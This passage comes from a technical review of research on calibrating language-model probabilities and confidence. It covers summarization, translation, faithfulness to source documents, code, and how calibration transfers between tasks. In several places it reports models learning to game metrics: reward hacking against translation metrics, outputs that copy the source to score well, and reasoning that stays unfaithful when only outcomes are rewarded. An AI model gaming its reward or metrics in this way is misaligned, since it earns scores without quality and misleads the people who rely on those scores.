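Zablotskaia and colleagues acknowledged that improved consistency doesn't protect against hallucinations that the NLI metric fails to detect, and that it may make a model less creative or helpful. They hadn't tried the method on tasks other than summarization or on models trained to follow instructions, but they expected it to improve the quality and factuality of generated text in a variety of applications. Summarization is a favourable case for the method because every summary comes with a source text that an NLI model can check it against.

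## Does the same training work for translation, question answering and other tasks?

The claim that sequence likelihood calibration generalises beyond summarization could mean that researchers can repeat the procedure on a new task, with candidates and a metric for that task, and get a better model. It could also mean that a model calibrated on one task is calibrated on another without further training. Success at the first is no evidence for the second, because retraining a model for each task doesn't test whether calibration transfers between tasks.

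The evidence supports the first claim fairly well. The procedure raised quality scores on four other text generation tasks, and a closely related method improved translation enough for human raters to notice. Most of this evidence concerns the outputs, and translation is the main case where researchers also checked whether the probabilities had become a better guide to quality.

### Questions, answers and descriptions of data

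Zhao and colleagues also applied SLiC to four tasks other than summarization, using their largest PEGASUS model (2 billion parameters). In SQuAD question generation, the model is given a passage and an answer and writes the question. In MS MARCO, it uses a set of passages to answer a search query in a full sentence. In WebNLG, it describes facts from a database, and in CommonGen, it writes a sentence that uses a few given words, such as "dog", "ball" and "throw".

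| Task | Metric | Fine-tuned | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD question generation | ROUGE-L | 52.59 | 53.28 |
| MS MARCO answers | ROUGE-L | 70.73 | 71.06 |
| WebNLG | ROUGE-2 | 52.97 | 55.52 |
| CommonGen | ROUGE-2 | 36.17 | 38.49 |

All four scores rose. Zhao and colleagues reused the settings that had worked best for summaries and tuned only the learning rate for each dataset, so the procedure seems to need little adjustment for a new task. The MS MARCO and CommonGen scores may be slightly too high because they come from the same validation data used to choose the learning rate.

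As in the summarization comparison, the calibrated models also used twice as many beams as the uncalibrated ones. In a smaller calibrated summarization model, going from five beams to ten added about 0.1 points to ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. That is tiny compared with the gains on WebNLG and CommonGen, but it could be a sizeable part of the 0.33-point gain on MS MARCO. The MS MARCO gain may be so small because 97.5% of the words in the answers appear in the input, which leaves little room for choice. But CNN/DailyMail summaries are also largely copied from the input, and their ROUGE-L rose by 3.5 points, so copying can't be the whole explanation.

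These metrics measure similarity to a reference, which matters more for question answering than for describing a dog and a ball. ROUGE-L scores a text by the longest series of words it shares with the reference in the same order. Suppose the reference answer is "The ferry crossing takes 40 minutes". The wrong answer "The ferry crossing takes 90 minutes" shares five of its six words and scores 0.83, while the right answer "It takes 40 minutes" scores 0.60. A model could therefore raise its ROUGE-L score by matching the usual phrasing more closely without getting more answers right.

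The scores don't measure calibration either, although they are indirect evidence that the model ranks its candidates better, because beam search chooses outputs by their probability. Zhao and colleagues did not report how closely probability tracked quality on these tasks, so a user would still not know whether a low-probability answer should be checked.

### Training a translation model on a correlation

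Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, went back to the problem that machine translation researchers had found in the 2010s, when wider beam searches produced worse translations. Their method resembles SLiC but replaces the rank loss with the Pearson correlation between log-probability and quality. For $k$ candidate translations of one sentence, with log-probabilities $z_i$ and quality scores $q_i$, the loss is

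$$L = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{z_i - \mu_z}{\sigma_z}\cdot\frac{q_i - \mu_q}{\sigma_q},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over those candidates.

If three candidate translations have quality scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 and log-probabilities of −14, −12 and −13, the best translation is the least probable. The correlation between quality and log-probability is −0.5, and the loss is 0.5. If training moves the log-probabilities to −12, −13 and −14, the correlation becomes 1 and the loss reaches its minimum of −1.

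Unlike the rank loss, the correlation depends on the spacing of the log-probabilities as well as their order. Log-probabilities of −10, −14 and −15 are in the right order with gaps of at least 1, so SLiC's rank loss with a margin of 1 would be zero. The correlation is only 0.94, because the quality scores are evenly spaced and the log-probabilities are not. But the correlation does not depend on the overall level of the log-probabilities, so it would again be 1 at −112, −113 and −114, although the model would almost never produce any of the three candidates. Wu and colleagues therefore add an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the best-scoring candidate, which keeps good translations probable.

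The training data started from 2,009 English sentences. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini translated each sentence 16 times into each target language, producing about 32,000 candidates per language. CometKiwi-XXL, a neural model that rates translations without a reference translation, scored the candidates. The method therefore needs few source sentences and no human translations, but it requires a model that translates well and a good metric.

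Wu and colleagues applied this training to Tower, a family of open models specialised in translation, and tested it on nine target languages from the WMT24 translation competition. The table compares the training with three alternatives: the official TowerInstruct models, which their developers fine-tuned on 637,000 examples; ordinary fine-tuning on the best-scoring candidate for each sentence; and CPO, a preference method similar to DPO that uses only the best and worst candidates. CometKiwi-XL and XCOMET are neural metrics on a scale of 0 to 100.

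| Training | CometKiwi-XL, 7B | XCOMET, 7B | CometKiwi-XL, 13B | XCOMET, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | 70.3 | 85.5 | 71.2 | 86.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the best candidates | 70.8 | 85.4 | 71.6 | 86.4 |
| CPO | 72.0 | 87.2 | 71.9 | 87.1 |
| Correlation loss | 72.9 | 88.0 | 73.8 | 89.3 |

Fine-tuning on the best candidates did no better than TowerInstruct on XCOMET, so the gain depended on learning from the mediocre and bad translations too, not just imitating GPT-4o-mini's good ones. Using the model's own translations as candidates worked about as well as using GPT-4o-mini's. CPO stopped improving beyond about eight candidates per sentence, while the correlation loss kept improving results, presumably because it uses all the candidates.

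The method also beat CPO on ALMA, another family of translation models. For translation out of English, the paper reports an XCOMET gain over CPO of 2.0 points, but this is based on a miscalculated average. The five calibrated scores in the table average 93.43, not 94.43, so the gain is about 1.0 point, close to the 0.8 points on the 7-billion-parameter Tower model. For translation into English, the gain was only about 0.4 points, and the method scored lower than CPO on Czech and Icelandic.

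### Did the translation probabilities become more informative?

Calibration evidently made the most probable translations much better. Before calibration, a 7-billion-parameter TowerInstruct model did worse with beam search, which looks for high-probability translations, than when CometKiwi-XXL picked the best of ten samples. After calibration, a search with five beams did about as well as picking the best of 100 samples, as measured by COMET, a metric that compares a translation with a reference. Wu and colleagues did not try very wide searches, such as 200 beams, so it is unclear whether quality would eventually fall, as it did in the older systems.

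They also used log-probability directly as a quality score for machine translations that expert translators had graded, about 1,000 each for English to German and English to Russian. For German, fine-tuning on increasing numbers of good translations raised the rank correlation between log-probability and the experts' grades only from about 0.515 to 0.54. Increasing the model's size from 7 to 13 billion parameters improved the translations but hardly affected this correlation. Calibration raised it much more, and the calibrated 13-billion-parameter model's log-probabilities matched the experts' grades better than CometKiwi's scores did.

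CometKiwi is a small model from 2022, but it was still a strong competitor. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) tested it on difficult pairs of human-rated translations and found that it matched the best newer reward models on German and beat them on Chinese. Wu and colleagues' model beat CometKiwi, but this is less surprising because their model learned from CometKiwi-XXL, a much larger relative, and probably owes some of its success to it.

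This is still the strongest evidence that ranking outputs by a metric can help users outside summarization. The loss compares only translations of the same sentence, whereas the experts graded translations of different sentences. A model could in principle learn to rank translations of the same sentence perfectly and still fail to rank translations across sentences, but here ranking across sentences improved too, as it did for SLiC-NLI's summaries. The graded translations came from other systems, so the test shows that the model can rank those, but not necessarily that it can identify its own bad translations. The result also concerns only ranking, so turning a log-probability into the probability that a translation is acceptable would still need a correction fitted to human judgments.

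### When translation metrics agree

A model that learns from a metric may learn the metric's mistakes, as has happened in translation. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) trained translation models directly on several metrics. With some of them, training collapsed and the models produced poor translations that still received high scores. *Mending the Holes* (2026) documents a variety of bad translations that MetricX, a newer metric from Google, failed to penalise, and links these gaps to reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

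Wu and colleagues checked for this by training the same TowerInstruct model on each of three metrics and evaluating it on all three. The table gives the change in average score.

| Metric used in evaluation | Trained on COMET | Trained on XCOMET | Trained on CometKiwi-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | +0.8 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| XCOMET | +1.4 | +2.8 | +2.7 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | +2.1 | +2.4 | +3.5 |

Every score rose, whichever metric was used for training. Training on CometKiwi-XXL raised COMET scores more than training on COMET itself did. Wu and colleagues suggest that COMET is less effective for training because it gives higher scores to translations that resemble the reference and so undervalues other good ones.

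This makes it very unlikely that the whole gain came from a quirk of one metric. The three metrics could still share a quirk, because they are all neural metrics from the same group of developers. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adding Chocolate to Mint* that most translation metrics have similar training data and architectures, so they may favour the same translations for reasons unrelated to quality.

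In their own experiments, a Tower model produced 20 translations of each English sentence into Chinese, and they used COMET to choose among them. This gave a COMET score of 88.4, compared with 87.2 for taking the most probable token at each step. CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX, which weren't used to make the choice, also improved. But BLEU, which counts matching phrases, fell from 44.5 to 40.2, and BLEURT, another neural metric, fell slightly. BLEU is a crude measure, so its fall alone doesn't prove that the translations were worse. However, Pombal and colleagues also compared COMET with human ratings and found the same distortion, with the system using COMET to choose its output receiving higher COMET scores than its human ratings warranted.

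The distortion was weaker when a metric influenced the model less directly. Pombal and colleagues also used metrics to select 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million. Each model did particularly well on the metric used to select its data, but most other metrics, including BLEU, also scored it higher than a model trained on a random selection. Training on a correlation probably falls between the two cases, but they did not test it.

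Pombal and colleagues' results undermine one argument in Wu and colleagues' paper. Wu and colleagues interpret their gains using an earlier estimate that when one system leads another by 1.99 XCOMET points, people agree that it is better at least 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues argue that such conversions from scores to human judgments stop working once a metric has influenced the system it is used to evaluate, because a given gain in score then reflects a smaller gain in quality.

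Human ratings avoid the problem. Wu and colleagues had bilingual speakers rate 200 pairs of translations on a scale from 0 to 6, without knowing which system produced each translation.

| | English to Chinese | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, TowerInstruct | 4.77 | 4.79 |
| Average rating, calibrated | 5.49 | 5.21 |
| Calibrated translation better | 106 | 93 |
| TowerInstruct translation better | 32 | 44 |
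| Tied | 62 | 63 |

In Chinese, the number of translations with a perfect rating doubled from 67 to 137. Most of the improvement came from fixing small errors of grammar, wording or tone, but 23 of the 67 translations that had been perfect received a lower rating after calibration. These differences are still large for 200 sentences, so it is implausible that the gain came mostly from gaming the metrics, though the metrics may exaggerate its size. For the other seven languages, the paper publishes only metric scores, and a metric from a different family, such as MetricX, would have made that evidence more convincing.

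### Training for consistency with a source

Researchers have since pursued SLiC-NLI's goal of consistency with a source in question answering and other tasks, mostly with reinforcement learning. A common algorithm is GRPO, which samples a group of outputs for each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Like SLiC, it trains a model by comparing the model's outputs for the same input.

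*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covered the widest range of tasks. Its method, CANOE, trains a model on 10,000 short questions, each with a passage that contains the answer. GPT-4o wrote the passages and questions from facts in Wikidata, a public database, so the right answer is always known. Some passages are deliberately false, and training rewards the model for agreeing with the passage even then. For example, if a passage gives the wrong country of origin for Super Mario, the model is rewarded for answering with that country.

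For each question, the model writes its reasoning, a long answer in full sentences and a short answer of a few words. A simple program checks the short answer. To check the long one, the method replaces the passage with the long answer and asks the model the question again. If the model still answers correctly, the long answer gets a reward. This check is easy to run, but it tests only whether the long answer contains the key fact, so one with the right country and an invented date would pass.

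The method nevertheless improved longer outputs. The table shows the percentage of outputs in which MiniCheck, a separate fact-checking model, classified every statement as supported by the source. The tasks are summarizing BBC articles (XSum, from the previous section), rewriting text in simpler language (WikiLarge) and writing long answers to questions (CLAPNQ). All the models are versions of Llama 3 8B.

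| Training | XSum | WikiLarge | CLAPNQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction-tuned model | 64.2 | 77.1 | 58.5 |
| DPO on faithful and unfaithful short answers | 65.2 | 78.2 | 59.1 |
| Preference training on XSum summaries | 70.3 | 80.3 | 59.8 |
| CANOE | 74.4 | 84.4 | 64.9 |

CANOE did better on summaries than a method trained on summaries, although it was trained only on questions and answers. It also raised accuracy by an average of 16 points across the 11 test datasets, counting MiniCheck's scores for the three longer tasks. Its accuracy on questions without a passage stayed about the same, so learning to follow false passages did not seem to damage the model's factual knowledge. The model's tendency to stick to the source carried over from one task to another, but this is different from having probabilities that indicate when it has strayed from the source.

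When Si and colleagues rewarded only the short answers, the model also developed SLiC-NLI's copying problem, in a more extreme form. It copied fragments of the source even when the task called for full sentences. GPT-4o rated the model's longer outputs 23.5 out of 100, down from 64.3 before training and compared with 79.7 for the full method. The researchers left out MiniCheck's score for this version because the copying had made it meaningless.

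Si and colleagues report that CANOE also made the model less overconfident, but their evidence is weak. They selected the 110 unfaithful outputs with the highest perplexity, meaning the lowest average token probability, from each model and found that CANOE's had higher perplexity than the other models'. A model that had become less confident about everything would give the same result. To test calibration, they would also have needed to check whether faithful outputs had higher probabilities than unfaithful ones.

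Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, built the model's probabilities into the reward itself. Their models answer questions from a set of retrieved documents, only some of which are relevant. The reward depends on how much less probable an answer becomes when the most important document is missing:

$$E(y) = \log p(y \mid q, D) - \log p(y \mid q, D \setminus \{d^*\}),$$

where $q$ is the question, $D$ is the set of documents and $d^*$ is the relevant document whose removal lowers the probability most. If an answer has a log-probability of −4 with all the documents and −9 without $d^*$, then $E$ is 5, so the answer relied heavily on that document. If the second figure is −4.2, the model could have answered from memory or from the other documents, and such a small difference earns nothing.

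Length was a problem here too. With $E$ alone as the reward, the model soon produced long, repetitive answers that ran to the maximum length. Dividing $E$ by the number of tokens stopped the model from learning to write longer answers at all, so Tan, Jiao and colleagues divided by the square root of that number instead. An answer can also earn a high reward and still be wrong, because the document may be wrong or the model may have misread it. In most tests, multiplying the reward by 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one worked best. With Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, this combined reward gave an average accuracy of 85.0%, compared with 83.6% for rewarding correctness alone. On a test of faithfulness to the documents, the figures were 89.4% and 86.7%.

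With this training, the model came to depend more on its sources. Answers became steadily less probable without the key document, while their probability with it rose early and then stayed stable. But Tan, Jiao and colleagues did not test whether more probable answers were more often correct, so the result does not show whether the probabilities became more reliable.

Three other projects reward faithful reasoning before an answer and report results about outputs. *GRACE* (2026) found that rewarding a 1.7-billion-parameter model only for its final answers improved the answers but lowered the faithfulness of its reasoning steps from 67.7 to 63.6, according to one of two judge models. Adding a reward for each faithful step improved both. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) also found that rewarding only outcomes led to more unfaithful reasoning behind correct answers. *Beyond Correctness*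 (2025) improved the faithfulness of models that search for information, with similar accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks.

Rewarding consistency therefore also helps on tasks other than summarization. But most of these tests use questions with short, easily checked answers, and even there, rewarding correct answers did not by itself produce faithful reasoning. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* lists dialogue, long-form writing and code reasoning among the tasks on which its method remains unproven.

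### Code

Programming should suit this kind of training, because running tests checks a program more directly than comparing it with a reference. Developers could sample several programs for each problem, count how many tests each one passes and train the model to give higher probability to the ones that pass more. The tests would have to be thorough, since a wrong program can pass weak tests.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) examines a related property in models that write both programs and tests. It calls a model code-test calibrated if two estimates of a program's correctness agree: the total probability the model gives to programs that behave the same way, which is much like semantic confidence, and the chance that the program passes a test written by the model. If 60% of the programs a model writes for a task behave like a given one, that program should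 pass 60% of the model's tests. Current frontier models failed to meet this condition in the paper's experiments.

A model that met this condition could still be wrong. Suppose a model misreads a request to sort a list in descending order and always writes programs that sort it in ascending order. If its tests contain the same mistake, every program passes every test, and both estimates are 100%. Low agreement between programs and tests can show that a model is unsure what the task requires, but detecting a confident misunderstanding requires tests from another source.

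## Does calibration learned on one task hold on another?

Calibration learned on one task carries over only partly to another. Training a model's confidence on some questions, or correcting it afterwards, usually lowers the calibration error on other kinds of question too, because most models start out overconfident almost everywhere. But the remaining error is often large, and it can grow when the new task is much easier than the old one. The ranking of answers by output probability usually transfers to a new task better than the probability values do.

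### How an average can hide two errors

Calibration is measured as an average over a set of questions. Suppose a model answers 100 history questions and 100 chemistry questions, all with 70% confidence, and gets 90 of the history questions and 50 of the chemistry questions right. Overall it is right on 140 of 200, or 70%, so its ECE is zero, even though it is 20 points underconfident about history and 20 points overconfident about chemistry.

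The overall figure also depends on the mix of questions. If four in five questions were about chemistry, accuracy would be 58% and the same model would be overconfident by 12 points.

Correcting a model's confidence on one task can worsen its calibration on another. A model might report 70% confidence on both history and chemistry questions, but get 90% of the history questions and 50% of the chemistry questions right. A developer who looked only at history would raise the reported confidence to 90%, which would double the error on chemistry from 20 points to 40. No rescaling can fix both subjects at once, because it changes 70% to the same value for each.

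A stricter requirement, called multicalibration, is that confidence match accuracy within every group in a chosen collection:

$$\Pr\bigl[\text{correct} \,\big|\, \text{confidence} = c,\ \text{question in } g\bigr] = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ and every group } g.$$

A model can be required to be calibrated on each of several groups of questions, which can overlap, such as chemistry questions, questions in French and long questions. A model that meets this requirement stays calibrated on any mixture of the groups. The groups can't include every possible set of questions, because a single question is also a set, and its answer is either right or wrong, so the model would have to give every answer a confidence of 0 or 1. Someone therefore has to choose the groups and find enough labelled questions in each, and a new task may not resemble any of them.

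Ordinary training on text makes a model somewhat more multicalibrated. A model that can recognise a chemistry question can lower its loss by adjusting its probabilities on chemistry alone. This may be why Nakkiran and colleagues' base models were calibrated on each of four datasets separately and not just on average. Post-training removes much of this pressure towards calibration, so developers who want to restore it have to choose which questions to restore it on.

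### Training a model to state its confidence

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether calibration transfers between tasks, using verbalised confidence. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro (college-level multiple choice, mostly with ten options), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and TriviaQA. They then tested the models on new questions from these datasets and on MetaMedQA (medical cases), LegalBench (legal reasoning) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), which were not used in fine-tuning.

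To create the training targets, they sampled ten answers to each question and counted how many agreed with the most common one. The target confidence was the model's accuracy on all the questions in that dataset with the same level of agreement. For example, if the model was right on only 35% of the MMLU-Pro questions where eight of the ten answers matched, it would learn to state a confidence of about 0.35 on those questions. It also learned to give its own most common answer, whether or not that was right, so its accuracy hardly changed.

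The table shows the results of training on all three datasets together.

| Test set | ECE, GPT-4.1-mini | AUROC, GPT-4.1-mini | ECE, Llama 3.1 70B | AUROC, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.61 → 0.04 | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.54 → 0.06 | 0.51 → 0.71 |
| GSM8K | 0.75 → 0.06 | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.66 → 0.05 | 0.62 → 0.84 |
| TriviaQA | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.75 → 0.86 | 0.27 → 0.08 | 0.73 → 0.76 |
| MetaMedQA (unseen) | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.27 → 0.09 | 0.54 → 0.71 |
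| LegalBench (unseen) | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.34 → 0.08 | 0.60 → 0.64 |
| TruthfulQA (unseen) | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.08 → 0.18 | 0.66 → 0.67 |

Calibration improved greatly on familiar datasets. Training on GSM8K alone did slightly better there, cutting GPT-4.1-mini's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.75 to 0.04. ECE also fell on medicine and law, but only to about 0.2 for GPT-4.1-mini. On TruthfulQA, ECE roughly doubled for both models, even though their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as before.

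The choice of training questions probably explains the TruthfulQA result, although the paper doesn't test this. Steyvers and colleagues left out many of the questions on which all ten samples agreed, because there were so many of them. The models often got the remaining questions wrong. GPT-4.1-mini correctly answered 30% of the MMLU-Pro test questions and 21% of the GSM8K ones, but 81% of the TruthfulQA ones. A model trained to express low confidence on hard questions may be underconfident on easier ones.

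Some of the apparent transfer may therefore come just from lower confidence. By a rough calculation, GPT-4.1-mini was right on about 32% of its training questions. A model that gave a confidence of 0.32 for every answer would have an ECE of about 0.02 on MMLU-Pro and nearly 0.5 on TruthfulQA. The fine-tuned model did much better than that on TruthfulQA, and its AUROC rose on all six datasets, so it had learned more than to lower its average confidence. But when the training and test tasks are both hard, a fall in ECE is weak evidence that a model has learned to judge its own answers.

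Training on a single dataset can also lower calibration error on other tasks while other measures barely improve or get worse. After GPT-4.1-mini was trained only on TriviaQA, its expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.61 to 0.20, but its AUROC rose only from 0.53 to 0.55. On GSM8K, its ECE halved to 0.38, but its accuracy fell from 21% to 6%.

Steyvers and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1-mini to state the raw level of agreement, without converting it to an accuracy. The AUROC was about the same, but the ECE on the three training datasets was 0.23 to 0.37, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 with the conversion. Most of the calibration therefore came from the conversion, which differs between datasets. Over all the questions in each dataset, the raw agreement had an ECE of 0.08 on TriviaQA and 0.29 on MMLU-Pro. A model can learn to estimate how much its answers would vary, but how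 that variation relates to accuracy depends on the questions.

### Rating one answer and comparing two

A model that can rate its confidence in its answers should also be able to compare them. If it would state 0.8 for one question and 0.6 for another, it should pick the first when asked which it is more likely to get right. Steyvers and colleagues trained separate models to make this choice on pairs of questions, using the level of agreement to determine the correct pick.

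Training a model to rate its confidence did not reliably improve its comparisons, or vice versa. On the three unseen datasets, training GPT-4.1-mini on comparisons left the average ECE of its ratings unchanged and lowered their AUROC by 0.02. Training on ratings made it slightly worse at picking the question with the more consistent answers. The comparison examples contained no numbers, so we wouldn't expect training on them to improve calibration. More surprisingly, it also didn't help the model give higher ratings to its better answers. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned rating and comparing as separate skills.

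Training on both tasks together helped in part. GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell to 0.15 on both MetaMedQA and LegalBench, and Llama's fell to 0.05 and 0.03. But on TruthfulQA, both models remained worse calibrated than before any training. Joint training also improved GPT-4.1-mini's comparisons on unseen datasets from 0.67 to 0.73 (0.5 is chance), but Llama's fell from 0.69 to 0.66. Two models are too few to show which result is more typical.

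### Output probabilities on easier and harder questions

Output probabilities can stay almost the same when a task gets harder and accuracy falls. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested several confidence scores on GSM8K and on GSMHard, which has the same kind of problems with larger numbers. One score was the average probability of all the tokens in a response, including the reasoning. For Llama 3.1 8B, this score had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05 on GSM8K, which looks well calibrated without any correction, but 0.46 on GSMHard. Accuracy fell from 82% to 35% while the average token probability stayed at about 0.8, so its match with accuracy on GSM8K was largely a coincidence.

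They also fitted corrections on one dataset and applied them unchanged to the other. This time they measured confidence as the average probability of the final answer's tokens. The table gives results for correction by isotonic regression.

| Model | Correction fitted on | Tested on | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, this correction | ECE, correction fitted on the test task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | GSMHard | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
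| Llama 3.1 8B | GSMHard | GSM8K | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 4B | GSM8K | GSMHard | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 4B | GSMHard | GSM8K | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

A correction learned on the easier dataset improved calibration on the harder one, GSMHard, while the reverse worsened it. Ma, Schell and colleagues therefore call this transfer strongly asymmetric. But the final errors are similar in both directions, and the asymmetry arises mainly because overconfidence was much greater on GSMHard before correction.

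Before correction, each ECE is almost equal to the model's error rate, which happens when nearly every answer has a confidence close to 100%. When the confidences are all alike, a correction can do little more than replace them with the average accuracy on the dataset it was fitted on. On the other dataset, it should then be off by about the difference in accuracy. That difference is 47 points for Llama and 24 for Qwen, close to the errors in the table. Temperature scaling gave the same pattern for Llama, but for Qwen the correction fitted on GSMHard slightly improved calibration on GSM8K.

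A correction fitted to one model can also fail on another. On GSM8K, the best temperature was 3.90 for Qwen and 1.82 for Llama. Applying Qwen's temperature to Llama raised its ECE from 0.17 to 0.82. Llama's accuracy was also 0.82, so the temperature must have pushed its confidence close to zero on almost every answer. Applying Llama's temperature to Qwen did no harm.

Calibration also depends on difficulty in AI agents, which work through a task in several steps with tools such as web search. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026), the token probabilities of an agent's last step had an ECE of 0.10 on simple factual questions, 0.42 on graduate-level science and 0.69 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The AUROC changed much less, falling from 0.70 on the factual questions to 0.61 on the science questions and 0.60 on Humanity's Last Exam.

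### When a ranking reverses

A ranking can also fail on a new dataset. Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied ten confidence scores in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*. Four come directly from output probabilities, and the others include P(True), verbalised confidence and semantic entropy. For each score, they trained a small neural network that takes only the score as input and estimates the probability that the answer is correct.

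They tested transfer between TriviaQA, SciQ (science questions) and PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and things. The table gives the ECE for Ministral 3 8B, averaged over the ten scores.

| Correction learned on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on SciQ | Tested on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| SciQ | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
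| PopQA | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

Every correction learned on one dataset and applied to another worked better than no correction. Corrections transferred well between TriviaQA and SciQ, but less well to and from PopQA, which Srey and colleagues attribute to PopQA's obscure subjects.

Qwen3 4B had a more serious failure that the averages don't show. Its sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.74 on TriviaQA and 0.70 on SciQ, but only 0.33 on PopQA, where a wrong answer had a higher probability than a right one about two times in three. A correction fitted on TriviaQA would assign higher confidence to more probable answers, so on PopQA it would tend to favour the wrong ones. The model still had useful information about those answers, since P(True) had an AUROC of 0.84 on PopQA. Ministral's sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.87 on the same dataset, so the questions alone don't explain the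 reversal.

Srey and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any score can discriminate. With $p$ for the model's accuracy and $I$ for the mutual information between the score and correctness, which measures how much knowing one tells you about the other,

$$\bigl|\mathrm{AUROC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigr| \le \sqrt{\frac{I}{2p(1-p)}}.$$

When accuracy is 50% and the score carries 0.005 nats of information, the AUROC must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Rescaling the score adds no information, so it can't raise the upper limit.

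### Confidence from a model's internal states

A separate program that reads the model's internal activations has more information to use. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained such a program, CoCal, while training Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 mathematics problems. After each attempt, CoCal received the model's activations and a label showing whether the answer was right. CoCal had its own parameters, so its training couldn't interfere with the model's.

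They then tested CoCal and other methods on five mathematics benchmarks and five datasets of factual questions. The methods that needed training were trained only on mathematics.

| Confidence | ECE, mathematics | ECE, factual | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.172 | 0.559 | 0.843 | 0.717 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.129 | 0.322 | 0.904 | 0.739 |
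| RLCR (verbalised) | 0.105 | 0.354 | 0.857 | 0.666 |
| DCPO (verbalised) | 0.139 | 0.483 | 0.831 | 0.624 |
| Same program as CoCal, trained afterwards | 0.120 | 0.176 | 0.872 | 0.667 |
| CoCal | 0.103 | 0.104 | 0.896 | 0.726 |

(The last two rows combine two versions of each program. The ECE comes from the version that learned how often the model solved each question, and the AUROC from the version that learned only whether each answer was right.)

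CoCal's ECE was almost the same on both kinds of question, the best result for transfer between distant tasks in any of these studies, but it became worse at picking out wrong answers. The methods that train the model to state a confidence did much worse on factual questions, which is consistent with RLCR's high errors on unseen datasets in earlier tests.

The token probabilities were again misleading about difficulty. The model's average confidence by this measure was 0.72 on the mathematics questions, where it was right 64% of the time, and 0.87 on the factual questions, where it was right 31% of the time. Within the factual datasets, however, the same probabilities ranked answers better than RLCR or DCPO did, and almost as well as CoCal. A correction fitted on some factual questions could have made good use of that ranking.

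CoCal also worked on versions of the model from other stages of training, with an ECE between 0.09 and 0.12. It improved the confidence of models trained with DCPO, but its results were inconsistent on later RLCR models. Ni and colleagues suggest that RLCR changes the activations more because the model also learns to write an analysis of its uncertainty.

In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) trained simple linear predictors to estimate whether a model will answer correctly, using its activations before it answers. With 500 training examples, the expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.19 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.27 on a different dataset from the same domain, such as another set of mathematics problems. The predictors performed substantially worse when transferred between factual recall, logic and mathematics, and Kale found no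 stable benefit from the method there.

These results don't contradict those of Ni and colleagues, because the two methods differ. CoCal reads the activations after the model has written its answer and learns from many attempts at tens of thousands of problems. Kale's predictors have a harder task and learn from far fewer examples. Training both methods on the same data would show which difference matters most. People who use closed models can't use either method, because they can't read the activations.

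### Does broader training help?

On factual questions, CoCal had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.104, compared with 0.176 for the same program trained after the model was finished. Both were trained on the same questions and the same number of attempts, but the later program's attempts all came from the finished model, while CoCal's also included mistakes the model made while it was still learning. Training on more varied failures seems to have made what CoCal learned less specific to mathematics.

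Zhang and colleagues also trained on varied data. Their method turns the token probabilities from every step of an agent's work into 48 measurements, such as how confidence changes between steps, how much it fluctuates within a step and how many steps the agent takes. A logistic regression then uses these to estimate the agent's chance of success. They trained one version, the General Agent Calibrator, on several datasets together and tested it on GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended tasks that it had not seen. It had the lowest ECE of the methods they compared. This is encouraging for output probabilities, because they are the calibrator's only source of information about confidence. But a low ECE alone does not show whether the calibrator can identify the tasks the agent failed.

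Training on varied subjects may not be enough for calibration to generalise if the questions are all of similar difficulty. Steyvers and colleagues' three training datasets covered very different subjects, yet their models became worse calibrated on TruthfulQA. On the unseen datasets, ECE improved more where the model was less accurate. For GPT-4.1-mini, ECE fell by 0.13 on LegalBench (58% accuracy), fell by 0.05 on MetaMedQA (69%) and rose by 0.08 on TruthfulQA (81%). The order was the same for Llama. These are only three datasets, and the models were also most overconfident where they were least accurate, which left more room for improvement. Together with the GSM8K and GSMHard results, they suggest that similar accuracy matters at least as much as similar subject matter.

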